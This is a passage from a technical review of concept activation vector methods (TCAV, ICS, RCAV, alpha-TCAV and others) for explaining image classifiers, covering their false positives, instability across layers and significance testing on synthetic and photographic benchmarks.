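| 50/50 data | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 60/40 data | (0.4, 2) | (0.20, 0.98) | 0.20 | 1 |
| 90/10 data | (1.6, 2) | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.62 | 1 |

In the 90/10 data, nine out of ten green bars are vertical, so the "green" direction points partly towards "vertical". Because the network uses orientation, the score wrongly shows colour as important. Even the mild imbalance of the 60/40 data causes this error, because the score depends only on the sign of each directional derivative, not its size.

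How much the CAV tilts depends on the classifier. In this toy layer, a classifier that maximizes the gap between red and green would not use orientation, because all four kinds of bar occur. Real layers rarely separate features this cleanly, so it is safer to balance the concept examples, with as many horizontal green bars as vertical ones.

Using photographs of birds, Schnoor and colleagues found that balancing can considerably change the share of images with positive sensitivity for the same network, attribute and class. They computed CAVs for the birds' attributes in two ways, by pooling all birds with the attribute, and by comparing birds with and without it within each species and then averaging.

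In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier and then examined it with images to which they had added an artefact that looks like a microscope lens. The network had never seen this artefact, so it could not have learned to use it, although an unfamiliar object may still disturb a network's output. The researchers raised the correlation between the artefact and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94 and compared how much importance different methods gave the artefact, as a share of the total over 18 concepts and classes. An equal share would be 5.6%.

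The share from a linear probe, which measures only whether a layer encodes a concept, rose with the correlation to as much as 12%. The CAV-based shares stayed high but fluctuated. When Rane and colleagues repeated the test with a timestamp that no network had seen in training, the share from classic CAVs varied between 0.5% and 11% depending on the set of images. So CAVs did produce false alarms, but these did not simply follow the correlation, and instability must account for part of them.

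Rane and colleagues' own method, ICON, gave both artefacts less than 1% in the last layers. It divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the concepts and the class label at once, and assigns any shared part to the strongest contributor. This rule is meant to prevent false alarms, but it could also hide a concept that the network uses alongside a stronger, correlated one.

### When colour has nothing to do with the answer

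If correlation is the only cause of the problem, balanced data should remove it. Schrouff and colleagues trained a three-layer network on bars whose colour was independent of their orientation, and it classified every test image correctly. They confirmed that it ignored colour by recolouring the bars and averaging the absolute change in the predicted probability, which was 0.0011. Using the absolute value makes this test stricter than the causal concept effect, in which rises on some images can cancel falls on others.

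TCAV still found colour significant in two of the three layers. The sensitivities were small, but they were positive in the first two layers, suggesting that green favoured "vertical", and negative in the third, suggesting the opposite.

Goyal and colleagues had reported no such failure with balanced colours. Their score for colour was 0, which they took as correct. But the two results may conflict less than they appear to. If every colour sensitivity in their network was slightly negative, the score would be 0 and would differ significantly from 0.5 or from the scores of random CAVs. Swapping red and green in the concept examples would then reverse the CAV and change the score from 0 to 1. The score of 0 is a success for TCAV only if the sensitivities were exactly zero or if 0 stood for a concept that had failed the significance test. Goyal and colleagues report the score but not the sensitivities.

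Precision and the choice of layer could also explain part of the difference. An effect of 0.0011 rounds to the 0.00 in Goyal and colleagues' table, while a count of signs gives it the same weight as an effect of 0.5. Goyal and colleagues also report only one score per network. Schrouff and colleagues report three, from different layers, and one was not significant, so someone who looked only at that layer would have seen no problem.

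The network encoded colour but did not use it, and a linear classifier could separate red from green perfectly in all three layers. The colour CAV is therefore very steady from run to run, and if a steady CAV tilts even slightly towards the gradient, its sensitivity has the same sign nearly every time. In the significance test, that consistency counts as evidence that the network uses the concept.

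Schrouff and colleagues trained a second network to name the colour, and it kept almost no information about orientation. The classifiers for orientation scored 59, 54 and 51 in its three layers, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, so a CAV for orientation in that network is close to a random direction. Schrouff and colleagues recommend screening out such CAVs beforehand by checking that the classifier separates the concept examples better than one trained on shuffled labels. But the colour CAVs in the first network pass this check easily.

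*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) found false positives on ordinary photographs too, in every layer it tested, for classes that seemed unrelated to the concepts. The next section covers its fixes to the significance test.

### Why the score can only be 0 or 1

The cause is easiest to see when only a linear step separates the activations from the logit, as in the architectures that Rahman and colleagues examined. With activations $a$, weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$, the logit is $h_k(a) = w_k \cdot a + b_k$, so every image has the same concept sensitivity, $w_k \cdot v_C$. The score is 1 if this number is positive and 0 otherwise, so no single CAV can give an ignored concept the neutral score of 0.5. Even a CAV exactly at right angles to the weights gets 0, and an exact right angle almost never occurs. In a layer with 2,048 activations, a random direction is typically about one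 degree off a right angle to the weights, and the score is 1 if the angle is under 90 degrees and 0 if it is over.

Using the predicted probability instead of the logit does not help in a network with two classes. The probability always rises with the logit, so the sensitivity keeps its sign.

At such a layer, a score between 0 and 1 can come only from averaging over several CAVs. Schnoor and colleagues model the sensitivity of one input as a normally distributed number with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples behind the CAV. The sensitivity is positive with probability

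$$P(S > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the concept is perfectly neutral, $\mu$ is 0 and the probability is one half for every $N$. The score is then a coin flip between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/4, the largest that a number between 0 and 1 can have.

If the concept has a trivial influence, more examples make the score more extreme. With $\mu/\sigma = 0.02$, the sensitivity is positive in 58% of runs with 100 examples and in 98% with 10,000. An analyst who collects more data to settle a borderline case will therefore tend to find that the concept matters, even if its influence is trivial.

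This fits the results of Schrouff and colleagues, whose TCAV scores for irrelevant concepts had two peaks, at 0 and at 1, and could jump from one to the other when they resampled the examples. The derivation covers only layers followed entirely by linear steps. Earlier layers usually feed into units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The network is still linear over any region where the same units stay on, so images in that region share a gradient, but the sign can differ between regions.

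### Objects pasted on scenes

Results from such simple bars might not carry over to photographs. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a larger test called BAM from real photographs. They cut out ten kinds of object, such as dogs, birds and backpacks, and pasted them at random positions onto ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of the 100 combinations has 1,000 images, so knowing the object does not help predict the scene.

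They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then removed one part of the image at a time.

| Network | Full image | Only the object | Only the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the object | 91.1% | 93.1% | 9.7% |
| Names the scene | 94.0% | 9.8% | 95.5% |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy. Each network needed its own part of the image and did slightly better without the other part, so the ground truth is much clearer here than in the caption experiment. Only one part of the image indicates the class here, whereas both the caption and the object did in that experiment.

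A concept such as "dog" should therefore matter to the object network and not to the scene network. Yang and Kim's model contrast score is the importance an explanation method assigns to the concept in the object network minus the importance it assigns in the scene network. They use the difference because a method that rated every concept as unimportant would look perfect if tested on the scene network alone.

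TCAV had the highest contrast score of all the methods Yang and Kim compared, just ahead of Grad-CAM. A high contrast is not necessarily correct, so this may not contradict the results with bars. Schrouff and colleagues later pointed out that the ideal contrast for TCAV is 0.5, because a concept should score 1 where it matters and 0.5 where it does not. If an irrelevant concept scores 0, the contrast is 1. This would rank higher on Yang and Kim's measure, even though a score of 0 wrongly implies that dogs make the model less likely to predict the scene.

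The way they computed the TCAV scores could also hide the two peaks. They tested the dog concept at several layers, dropped the layers where it was not significant, and averaged the rest. Averaging a few 0s and 1s gives values in between. Dropping layers removes the neutral results, so a concept that was neutral in four layers and significant by chance in a fifth would get its score from the fifth alone.

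Yang and Kim also made a graded version, in which they trained ten networks on scene images with pasted dogs. The number of scene types with a dog in every image rose from one for the first network to all ten for the last, and always included bamboo forests. The more scene types share the dog, the less it helps to identify a bamboo forest, so a network should rely on it less. TCAV tracked the networks' loss of accuracy on bamboo forests without dogs more closely than any other method.

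The losses did not change gradually with the number of scene types, though. Removing the dog lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points when dogs appeared in one to six scene types, and by at most 2 when they appeared in seven or more. A method that only told these two groups of networks apart would also show a strong correlation, so the result is little evidence that TCAV can measure finer degrees of reliance. It still favours TCAV over several saliency methods, which barely changed across the ten networks.

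### Integrated conceptual sensitivity

Schrouff and colleagues proposed to replace the sign with an estimate of how much the concept changed the prediction. Their measure, integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS), applies integrated gradients to a layer's activations, as Visual-TCAV later did. The path runs from the activations $a'$ of a baseline, which stands for an input without information, to the activations $a$ of the real image:

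$$\mathrm{ICS} = \big((a - a') \cdot v_C\big) \int_0^1 \nabla h_k\big(a' + t(a - a')\big) \cdot v_C \; dt .$$

This is again a distance multiplied by an average slope, but both now run in the direction of the concept, and $h_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ instead of its logit. Like Visual-TCAV, ICS explains single images and can be averaged over a class. (Schrouff and colleagues also tested it on people, in the simulation study covered later.)

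For the last layer of a network with two classes, and a baseline at which the network is undecided, the integral has an exact solution:

$$\mathrm{ICS} = \cos^2\theta \,\left(p - 0.5\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the CAV and the weights, and $p$ is the predicted probability. This is the case in which TCAV can give only 0 or 1. Take an image with $p = 1$. At an angle of 89 degrees the TCAV score is 1, while ICS is about 0.00015. At 60 degrees the TCAV score is still 1, and ICS is 0.125.

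Reversing the CAV's direction does not change ICS, because the cosine is squared. The sign of ICS shows whether the image's position along the concept's direction raised or lowered the prediction compared with the baseline. In the bars network that predicts "vertical", the orientation concept scored about +50% for vertical bars and −50% for horizontal ones, while colour scored close to 0.

#### What counts as no information

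The baseline is a weak point because even plain black and white images were not neutral for the orientation network. It gave a white image a 100% chance of being a vertical bar and a black image a 62% chance. Random noise was worse, since the network usually classified it confidently, sometimes as vertical and sometimes as horizontal.

Schrouff and colleagues therefore also tried baselines that keep the image and remove the concept. The concept-forgetting baseline subtracts a fixed amount of the CAV, so that $a' = a - \lambda v_C$. ICS then reduces to

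$$\mathrm{ICS} = h_k(a) - h_k(a - \lambda v_C),$$

which is the fall in probability when the concept is taken out of the activations. This resembles the causal concept effect, but it edits a layer instead of an image, and no real image need produce the edited activations. The result also depends on λ. A small value makes every concept look unimportant, and a large one can make every direction look relevant. Schrouff and colleagues left the choice of λ to later work.

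#### Results on bars and photographs

In every layer, ICS distinguished the network that used a concept from the one that ignored it on the coloured bars, with typical contrasts between 0.33 and 0.56 for a black baseline. The TCAV contrasts were mostly close to 0 or 1. In the middle layer, the contrast for colour was 0 in almost every resample, so TCAV gave colour the same score in the network that sorted bars by colour as in the one that ignored it.

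On BAM, they compared the methods at several depths of ResNet50, a standard image network. The table shows the median contrast, with 95% intervals, for one object and one scene. The ICS results use the concept-forgetting baseline.

| Concept | Layer | TCAV contrast | ICS contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Third block | 0.04 (−0.36 to 0.51) | 0.00 (−0.19 to 0.23) |
| Dog | Fourth block | 0.37 (−0.02 to 0.91) | 0.07 (−0.07 to 0.21) |
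| Dog | Fifth block | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.65) |
| Dog | Last layer | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.75 (0.70 to 0.79) |
| Bedroom | Third block | 0.55 (0.32 to 0.69) | 0.10 (−0.08 to 0.29) |
| Bedroom | Fourth block | 0.42 (0.17 to 0.75) | 0.44 (0.17 to 0.68) |
| Bedroom | Fifth block | 0.85 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.72 (0.57 to 0.84) |
| Bedroom | Last layer | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.90 (0.87 to 0.92) |

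The TCAV contrasts become more extreme towards the end of the network, as expected from the derivation, because fewer nonlinear steps remain. ICS is clearly better in the last two rows for each concept. In the third block, ICS does not distinguish the networks, while TCAV's contrast for bedrooms is close to the ideal 0.5.

The size of ICS is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. In the last layer, the contrast for dogs was 0.75 with the concept-forgetting baseline, 0.17 with a black image and 0.05 with a baseline for which the network's output favoured no class.

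#### Enough examples for a good CAV

ICS also needs more concept examples than TCAV appears to. When a layer has many activations and the analyst has few examples, many directions separate the concept examples from the others, and the CAV may point far from the one that matters. ICS squares the cosine, which makes this error affect the score more. When Schrouff and colleagues reduced the number of examples per activation from 30 to 0.1 on the coloured bars, the contrast fell from about 45% to 15%.

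Adding altered copies of the concept pictures, such as flipped ones or ones with different brightness, could partly make up for a shortage of pictures. This improved the contrast in most layers with the concept-forgetting baseline, but only marginally with a black image as the baseline. The sign-based scores did not improve consistently.

An ICS near zero can therefore mean that the network ignores the concept or that the CAV is poor. This distinction matters most when someone is looking for bias. Schrouff and colleagues tested the class "basketball" in a network trained on ordinary photographs. TCAV gave scores of 1 to the ball, hoop, floor and jersey, 0.85 to perceived gender and 0.91 to skin tone. ICS ranked the ball first, and its results for gender and skin tone looked no different from chance. But the classifier behind the skin-tone CAV scored only 75%, compared with about 99% for the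 ball, hoop, floor and jersey, so a weak CAV could have lowered the skin-tone result. Schrouff and colleagues warn that their findings do not prove the network unbiased.

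## Altered textures and image contrast

The concept-forgetting version of ICS removes a concept from a layer's activations and records how far the prediction falls. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) instead added more of the concept and recorded how the prediction changed. They also built two data sets in which they could slightly edit a concept in any image, which let them check explanations image by image.

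### Textured clothes and high-contrast tissue

For the first data set, they took small pictures of clothes and replaced the surface of each garment with a texture from an image search. In the training set, T-shirts always had spirals, other shirts had zigzags, and the remaining classes had dots or stripes. To get the ground truth, they blended the spirals on a T-shirt 10% of the way towards zigzags and recorded how much the network's output changed.

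The second data set consists of slides of lymph-node tissue, some of them cancerous. Differences between scanners can mislead a medical model. To imitate this, Pfau and colleagues raised the contrast of only the cancerous tissue, so a network could learn to treat high contrast as a sign of cancer. The ground truth was the change in the network's output when they altered a slide's contrast by 3%, a difference people can hardly see.

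Such small edits avoid the unnatural images of a conflict test, and each edited image can be compared with its original. They show how the output responds to slightly more or less of the concept, which is what concept sensitivity should measure, but not how much of the prediction would remain without the concept.

### A step instead of a slope

Their method, Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV), starts with an ordinary CAV. The linear classifier separates pictures of one concept from pictures of the others, such as zigzags from spirals, dots and stripes. Each concept has 100 to 300 pictures. For each concept, Pfau and colleagues used the same number of pictures from each class, which helps keep the CAV from pointing partly towards a class.

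RCAV then moves the activations a fixed distance along the CAV and runs the rest of the network on the result:

$$s(x) = p_k\big(f_l(x) + \lambda v_C\big) - p_k\big(f_l(x)\big).$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, the CAV $v_C$ has length 1, and $\lambda$ is the step length, which was 10 in the main experiments. If a network responds to a concept only above some threshold, the slope below the threshold is zero, but a long enough step will reveal the response.

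RCAV's score for a whole class is the share of inputs for which $s(x)$ is at least zero, minus 0.5, so it ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. Like TCAV, it ignores the size of each effect and uses only its sign.

### Ranking the images

Pfau and colleagues checked, for every pair of images, whether each method put the two in the same order as the ground truth. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Data | RCAV | TCAV |
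|---|---|---|
| Tissue | 92% | 45% |
| Clothing | 64% | 53% |

The reported rank correlation (Kendall's τ) on the tissue slides was 0.85 for RCAV and −0.09 for TCAV. This restates the share of correctly ordered pairs, since τ is twice that share minus 1. A related test measured how well each method picked out the quarter of images with the largest true effects. On a scale where guessing gives about 0.25 and a perfect ranking gives 1, RCAV scored 0.89 on tissue and 0.56 on clothing, while TCAV scored 0.27 and 0.24.

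The tissue figure of 45% comes from TCAV's worst layer. The appendix gives results for four layers, here from the earliest to the latest:

| Layer | RCAV | TCAV | Contrast edit described by one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2d 3b | 92% | 45% | 50% |
| Mixed 5c | 89% | 68% | 37% |
| Mixed 6d | 83% | 69% | 80% |
| Mixed 7b | 91% | 70% | 84% |

RCAV is still ahead at every layer, but at three of the four TCAV does clearly better than chance.

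Pfau and colleagues blame TCAV's gradient, which treats the rest of the network as linear. Their results for different step lengths suggest this is only part of the explanation. At the earliest layer, steps of 0.1, 1 and 10 changed the probability by an average of 0.00002, 0.0002 and 0.002, so the average response was almost exactly proportional to the step. Even the step of 0.1 ordered 81% of the pairs correctly. A step that short should give nearly the same ranking as the gradient of the same output, unless the response curves sharply on individual images.

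One possible reason for the gap is that RCAV and the ground truth use the predicted probability, while TCAV as Kim and colleagues defined it uses the logit. Suppose more contrast raises the "cancer" logit by 0.1 on two slides. The probability rises from 0.5 to 0.525 on a slide the network was undecided about, but by only 0.001 on one it was already 99% sure was cancer. The two slides are then equal by the logit's gradient but far apart in the ground truth. Pfau and colleagues also describe TCAV's sensitivity as an inner product in one place and as a cosine similarity in another. A cosine ignores the gradient's length, which helps distinguish large effects from small ones.

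A more basic objection to the ranking test is that TCAV was built to describe classes, as Pfau and colleagues acknowledge, and uses only the sign of each image's sensitivity. If three slides have true effects of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 and TCAV gives them sensitivities of 3, 2 and 1, the ranking is reversed, but all three signs are right and so is the class score of 1. The test is therefore good evidence against using concept sensitivity to explain single images, but much weaker evidence against TCAV scores. Pfau and colleagues also designed RCAV, the data and the measures, and their ground truth closely resembles what RCAV computes, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

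RCAV's result on clothing was much weaker. It worked at two neighbouring layers and found nothing at the others, and an analyst without a ground truth would not know which layers to trust. Pfau and colleagues suggest that the network did not represent the textures uniformly. A CAV is a single direction, so it can describe an edit well only if the edit moves every image's activations in roughly the same way. They measured how well one direction could reproduce these movements, and report 24% to 44% for textures and 37% to 84% for contrast.

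That fits the difference between the data sets but not the differences between layers. In the table above, RCAV did best at a layer where one direction described 50% of the edit and worst at a layer where it described 80%. It is also unclear how to read these percentages, because the text calls them accuracy but the printed formula gives the share of the edit that the direction misses.

### Colour for aprons, texture for sharks

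Pfau and colleagues tested class scores separately, on ordinary photographs. They chose concepts that a standard network should ignore: colour for the class "apron" and texture for "great white shark". They counted a false positive whenever a method found one of these concepts significant.

| Method and test | Colour for aprons | Texture for sharks |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV with a t-test | 100% | 100% |
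| RCAV with a permutation test | 5% | 13% |
| The same, after correction for multiple tests | 0% | 0% |

The correction made no difference to TCAV, which still had 100% false positives.

They picked these controls by intuition. "Apron" was the first class in the label list that seemed unrelated to colour. Nobody recoloured the aprons to see whether the network's predictions changed, as Goyal and colleagues had done with the bars. A network might well use smooth grey skin to recognise sharks. Stripes and dots would then make it less likely to predict "shark", and a significant result would be correct. Pfau and colleagues considered using an untrained network, for which the correct result is known, but such networks often yield poor CAVs, so a low false-positive rate there might not carry over to trained networks.

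The percentages also rest on few tests. They are consistent with 20 tests for colour (four colours at five layers) and 15 for texture (three textures at five layers). Even if all 35 tests were independent, a method with a true false-positive rate of 8% would produce no false positives about one time in twenty.

Rane and colleagues have since used controls for which the right answer is known. They tested networks with artefacts that were absent from the training data. They also simulated images from a set of 100 concepts, 85 of which had no influence on the picture, though some of the 85 were correlated with concepts that did. They compared ICON and seven other methods, including two versions of TCAV, with the measured importance of each concept. At the inner layers, most of the error of all seven other methods came from these correlated concepts and from confounders, which influence both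 the picture and the label. Rane and colleagues caution that TCAV's error partly reflects its different scale, but the simulation confirms that false positives are a problem, even if some of the apparent false positives for sharks were correct.

### Why a t-test finds so much

Suppose a concept's TCAV scores average 0.55 over 500 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The t statistic is

$$t = \frac{0.55 - 0.5}{0.4/\sqrt{500}} \approx 2.8,$$

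which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. The concept passes easily, although its average is barely above neutral and the individual scores vary widely.

The 500 runs are also less informative than they look, because they share the same concept pictures. Let $\sigma_c$ be the standard deviation that comes from the choice of concept pictures and $\sigma_r$ the one that comes from the random pictures. With $R$ runs, the variance of the average score is

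$$\sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{R}.$$

The t-test accounts for only the second term, because the first never varies between runs. If $\sigma_c$ is 0.1 and $\sigma_r$ is 0.4, the true standard error is 0.102 instead of 0.018, and the t statistic falls from 2.8 to about 0.5. The analyst would need new concept pictures, or at least different subsets of the old ones, because more runs will not correct this.

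Pfau and colleagues point to a further problem, which concerns the scores that arise by chance. The scores of meaningless CAVs do not follow a normal distribution, and the t-test underestimates how much they vary. They therefore propose a permutation test:

1. Shuffle the concept labels among the pictures and train a CAV on the shuffled labels.
2. Compute its class score.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 500.
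4. Take as the p-value the share of shuffled CAVs whose scores are at least as far from neutral as the real concept's score.

The permutation test differs most clearly from a t-test when TCAV can give only 0 or 1. Suppose half of the meaningless CAVs score 0, the other half score 1, and the real concept scores 1 in every run. A t-test gives a very small p-value because the concept's average of 1 is far from the chance average of 0.5. The permutation test gives a p-value of 1 because every meaningless CAV is just as far from 0.5.

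This prevents false positives at such layers, but it also stops the test from detecting any concept. Pfau and colleagues note that when the rest of the network is linear, any fixed CAV gets an RCAV class score of −0.5 or 0.5. Every shuffled CAV then ties with the real one, so even a concept the network relies on completely will fail the test. To use this test, an analyst has to choose an earlier layer or measure size instead of counting signs.

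The researchers also mixed the tests and the sensitivity measures to see which mattered more. These are the false-positive rates for texture and sharks, without correction:

| Test | RCAV's sensitivity | TCAV's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | 13% | 60% |
| Comparison with random directions | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

Changing only the test lowers TCAV's rate from 100% to 60%, and changing only the sensitivity lowers it to 93%. Most of the improvement requires both changes, and the correction then lowers the rate to 0%. If the correction allowed for 15 tests, the threshold would be 0.05/15 = 0.0033, so a concept would be significant only if at most one of 500 shuffled CAVs matched the real one. A test this strict may miss real effects. Pfau and colleagues still found significant concepts when they repeated two experiments from the TCAV paper, but they note that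 the right answers in those experiments are unknown. For instance, nobody knows whether the network uses zigzags to recognise zebras.

*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) uses tests that guarantee a limit on false positives. They work like a series of bets against the hypothesis that the model's output is independent of the concept. If the hypothesis is true, the bettor cannot expect to gain, so the chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20. The guarantee covers only statistical dependence, and the output can depend statistically on a concept that the model doesn't use if that concept occurs together with something it does use. Tests that hold the other concepts fixed reduce this problem if the analyst has thought of the right ones.

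### Steadier CAVs

The more recent work mostly deals with the variation between runs. Wenkmann and Garreau derived the 1/N rate for the variance of CAVs from a theorem. Under mild conditions, a CAV computed with $N$ random examples satisfies

$$\sqrt{N}\,(v_N - v_\infty) \;\to\; \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma),$$

where $v_\infty$ is the direction it would reach with unlimited random examples. They checked the rate by training 50 CAVs for each of several values of $N$ between 10 and 300, measuring how much the CAVs differed, and repeating the whole procedure ten times.

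The theorem keeps the concept examples fixed, so $v_\infty$ depends on them. Using more random pictures reduces $\sigma_r$ but does not change $\sigma_c$. Wenkmann and Garreau compared CAVs with one another and say that, without a ground truth, they cannot tell which way of computing them is best.

For stability, they recommend subtracting the average activation of the random examples from that of the concept examples. In their tests on tabular data, this mean-difference CAV was the most stable for a given amount of computing time. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that it can point in a different direction from a classifier's CAV. This can happen, for example, when one activation records the concept plus background noise and another records only the noise.

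| | CAV | Sensitivity if the logit depends only on the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | (0.71, −0.71) | −0.71 |
| Mean difference | (1, 0) | 0 |

The classifier separates the examples best by subtracting the noise, so its CAV points partly away from the noise. If the network doesn't use the concept but responds to the noise, TCAV will score the concept as counting against the class. *Navigating Neural Space* tested this on computer-generated birds, for which the true sensitivity was known. In one network, noise in the classifier's CAV made the concept "wing" appear to have a negative influence when its true influence was positive, while the mean-difference CAV gave the correct sign.

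The mean difference has the opposite weakness, because it includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples. This is why the "green" direction pointed towards "vertical" in the unbalanced bar data. However, the choice of method does not always matter. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) shows that several apparently different kinds of CAV coincide when the two sets are the same size, although ridge regression also requires strong regularisation.

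Mean-difference CAVs are already in use under the name Robust TCAV, which is easy to confuse with RCAV. *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026) applies them to networks that predict where species occur, with concepts such as roads. According to the paper, Robust TCAV also applies a threshold of 0.05 to the sensitivities. A threshold takes some account of their size, but 0.05 may be large in one network and negligible in another because gradient scales differ.

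### α-TCAV and the number of runs

Schnoor and colleagues changed the score instead of the CAV. In their recommended version of α-TCAV, with $\tau_i$ for the standard deviation of the concept sensitivity $S_i$ across possible CAVs, the score of a class is

$$\mathrm{TCAV}^{(\kappa)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Phi\!\left(\frac{\kappa\, S_i}{\tau_i}\right).$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how sharply the score reacts to the sign. With $\kappa = 1$, each term is the estimated probability that the input's true sensitivity is positive. With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the score has the same expected value as the average of $s$ ordinary TCAV runs.

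The two settings can produce quite different scores because splitting the examples over several runs pulls the score towards 0.5. If an input's true sensitivity is two standard deviations above zero when a single CAV uses all the examples, the computed sensitivity is positive 98% of the time. Dividing the same examples among ten runs multiplies the standard deviation by √10, so the computed sensitivity in each run is positive only 74% of the time. The expected score falls from 0.98 to 0.74 with no change in the model, so an averaged score is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs and examples went into it.

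The smooth score can also give false positives. In the model of Schnoor and colleagues, if a concept is neutral and $\kappa = 1$, the score for a given input is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. At a layer followed only by a linear step, all images have the same gradient, so the whole class gets the same score. That score will be above 0.9 or below 0.1 one time in five, so an analyst still needs a significance threshold.

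Schnoor and colleagues tested the scores on photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten species, and 40, 160 or 400 examples per CAV. For each setting, they computed 250 CAVs and compared the scores with the signs from a reference CAV computed on separate data. The version with $\kappa = 1$ agreed best with a reference that pooled all species, while the version that imitates averaged runs generally agreed better with a reference balanced by species. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed under either.

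Both references are CAVs, and the researchers say that agreement with them does not establish a causal effect of the concept. Measured against the balanced reference, the class-level error of some smoothed scores rose slightly as the number of examples grew. More examples reduced the noise but did not remove the difference between a direction confounded with species and one that was not.

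## Synthetic shapes whose every attribute is known

Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a data set of computer-drawn shapes, to study what a CAV can represent besides the concept it is named after. Each image shows four objects, and the experimenter controls each object's colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position.

The standard version has six colours, five shapes and three textures, and a simpler version has three colours, four shapes and three textures. Every combination of two or three attributes is a class, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles". The simpler version has 69 classes, and one image can belong to several of them.

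In the caption experiment, high accuracy did not show whether a network relied on the object or the word. Elements removes this ambiguity because an image without a striped triangle may still contain a triangle and a striped circle. A network that is almost always right must therefore detect which attributes belong to the same object. Nicolson and colleagues' network classified 99.98% of the validation images correctly.

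Elements also lets experimenters link two attributes, for example by colouring only triangles red, or place a concept on one side of the image. The caption experiment always put captions at the bottom and treated each object as a single concept. Nicolson and colleagues infer the ground truth from accuracy instead of changing an attribute and measuring the output. This inference works well when the attributes vary independently, but less well when they are linked.

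### The same concept at different layers

An analyst has to choose a layer for TCAV, and the choice can reverse the result. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer of the Elements network and a negative one at the next. The classifiers that produced the shape CAVs were more than 93% accurate at every layer tested, so poor classification does not explain the difference. A cross is not evidence of a solid red square, so the positive score is misleading, but with an ordinary network the analyst would not know which score to reject.

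Nicolson and colleagues asked when two CAVs at different layers could be equivalent. Let $f$ be the part of the network between the layers, $u$ the first CAV and $v$ the second. Adding $u$ before $f$ would have to have the same effect as adding $v$ after it, for all activations $a$:

$$f(a + u) = f(a) + v .$$

They proved that this requires $f$ to be linear, apart from a component that repeats with a period of exactly $u$. Even a single unit that replaces negative numbers with zero does not meet this requirement. If $u$ is 1, the unit's output rises by 1 when the activation starts at 2, by 0.5 when it starts at −0.5, and not at all when it starts at −3, so no single $v$ matches all three.

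In a network trained on photographs, the CAVs for stripes at different layers were closer to equivalent than random CAVs were, but even a vector optimised to be equivalent left a mismatch. Images generated to match the "car" CAV showed box-like forms at earlier layers and recognisable parts of cars at later ones. Scores from different layers therefore measure related but different versions of a concept.

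To measure how often the scores disagree, Nicolson and colleagues took the share $s$ of layers where the concept scored above the average random CAV, and computed $|2(s - 0.5)|$. This measure is 1 if all layers fall on the same side and 0 if they are evenly split. It averaged 0.841 over 690 pairs of concept and class in Elements, and 0.868 over 96 pairs in the photograph network. If eight layers each fell on either side at random, the average would be about 0.27. Most scores agree in direction, but 23% of the Elements pairs and 14% of the photograph pairs scored 0.5 or less. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs at several layers, which would at least reveal such conflicts.

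Some of the disagreement comes from how the analyst computes the CAV. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) compared scores at several layers with those at the penultimate layer, where only a linear step remains before the logits. It measured agreement as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the scores. It computed the CAV either by mean difference or with a support vector machine, a classifier that depends mainly on the examples closest to the boundary.

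| Data and network | Layer | Mean difference | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, Inception | Last block | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Skin lesions, ResNet50 | Second-to-last block | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Everyday photographs, ResNet50 | Second-to-last block | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Everyday photographs, ResNet50 | Five blocks from the end | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Across the networks, agreement was mostly above 0.75 for the last few layers and tended to be lower in earlier layers. The mean difference usually gave better agreement, but not on everyday photographs. Aslam and colleagues suggest using the penultimate layer as a quick substitute for its neighbours. However, a single CAV can only give a score of 0 or 1 at that layer, and agreement between layers does not show that the scores are correct.

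*GCAV* (2025) builds one CAV for all layers, after finding that ordinary TCAV gave every tested concept a high score for "zebra" at one layer of GoogleNet. A shared CAV makes the scores more consistent, but it can hide differences that matter. Rane and colleagues used ICON to examine their skin-cancer classifiers and found that two networks encoded the microscope artefact in their early layers, but only the network that had learned to use it kept it in the later layers. An analyst who averaged over the layers could miss this difference.

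### Red triangles: a worked example

A CAV is entangled when it represents another concept as well as its own. The coloured bars linked a concept to the class label, whereas Elements can link two concepts to each other. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of the simpler data set:

- In E1, every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely.
- In E2, only triangles can be red, but triangles can also be green or blue.
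- In E3, all triangles are red and nothing else is.

A layer with two activations shows what this does to the CAVs. The first activation is 1 for a red object and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 for a triangle and 0 otherwise. Suppose each image has one object and every permitted combination of colour and shape is equally common. E2 then has nine combinations. One is red and three are triangles, so the average activations of random examples are (1/9, 1/3). All red examples are triangles, so their average is (1, 1). The difference between the two averages is (8/9, 2/3), which becomes (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to length 1.

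Suppose a network's logit for "striped triangles" depends on the triangle activation but not the red one, and its gradient here is (0, 1).

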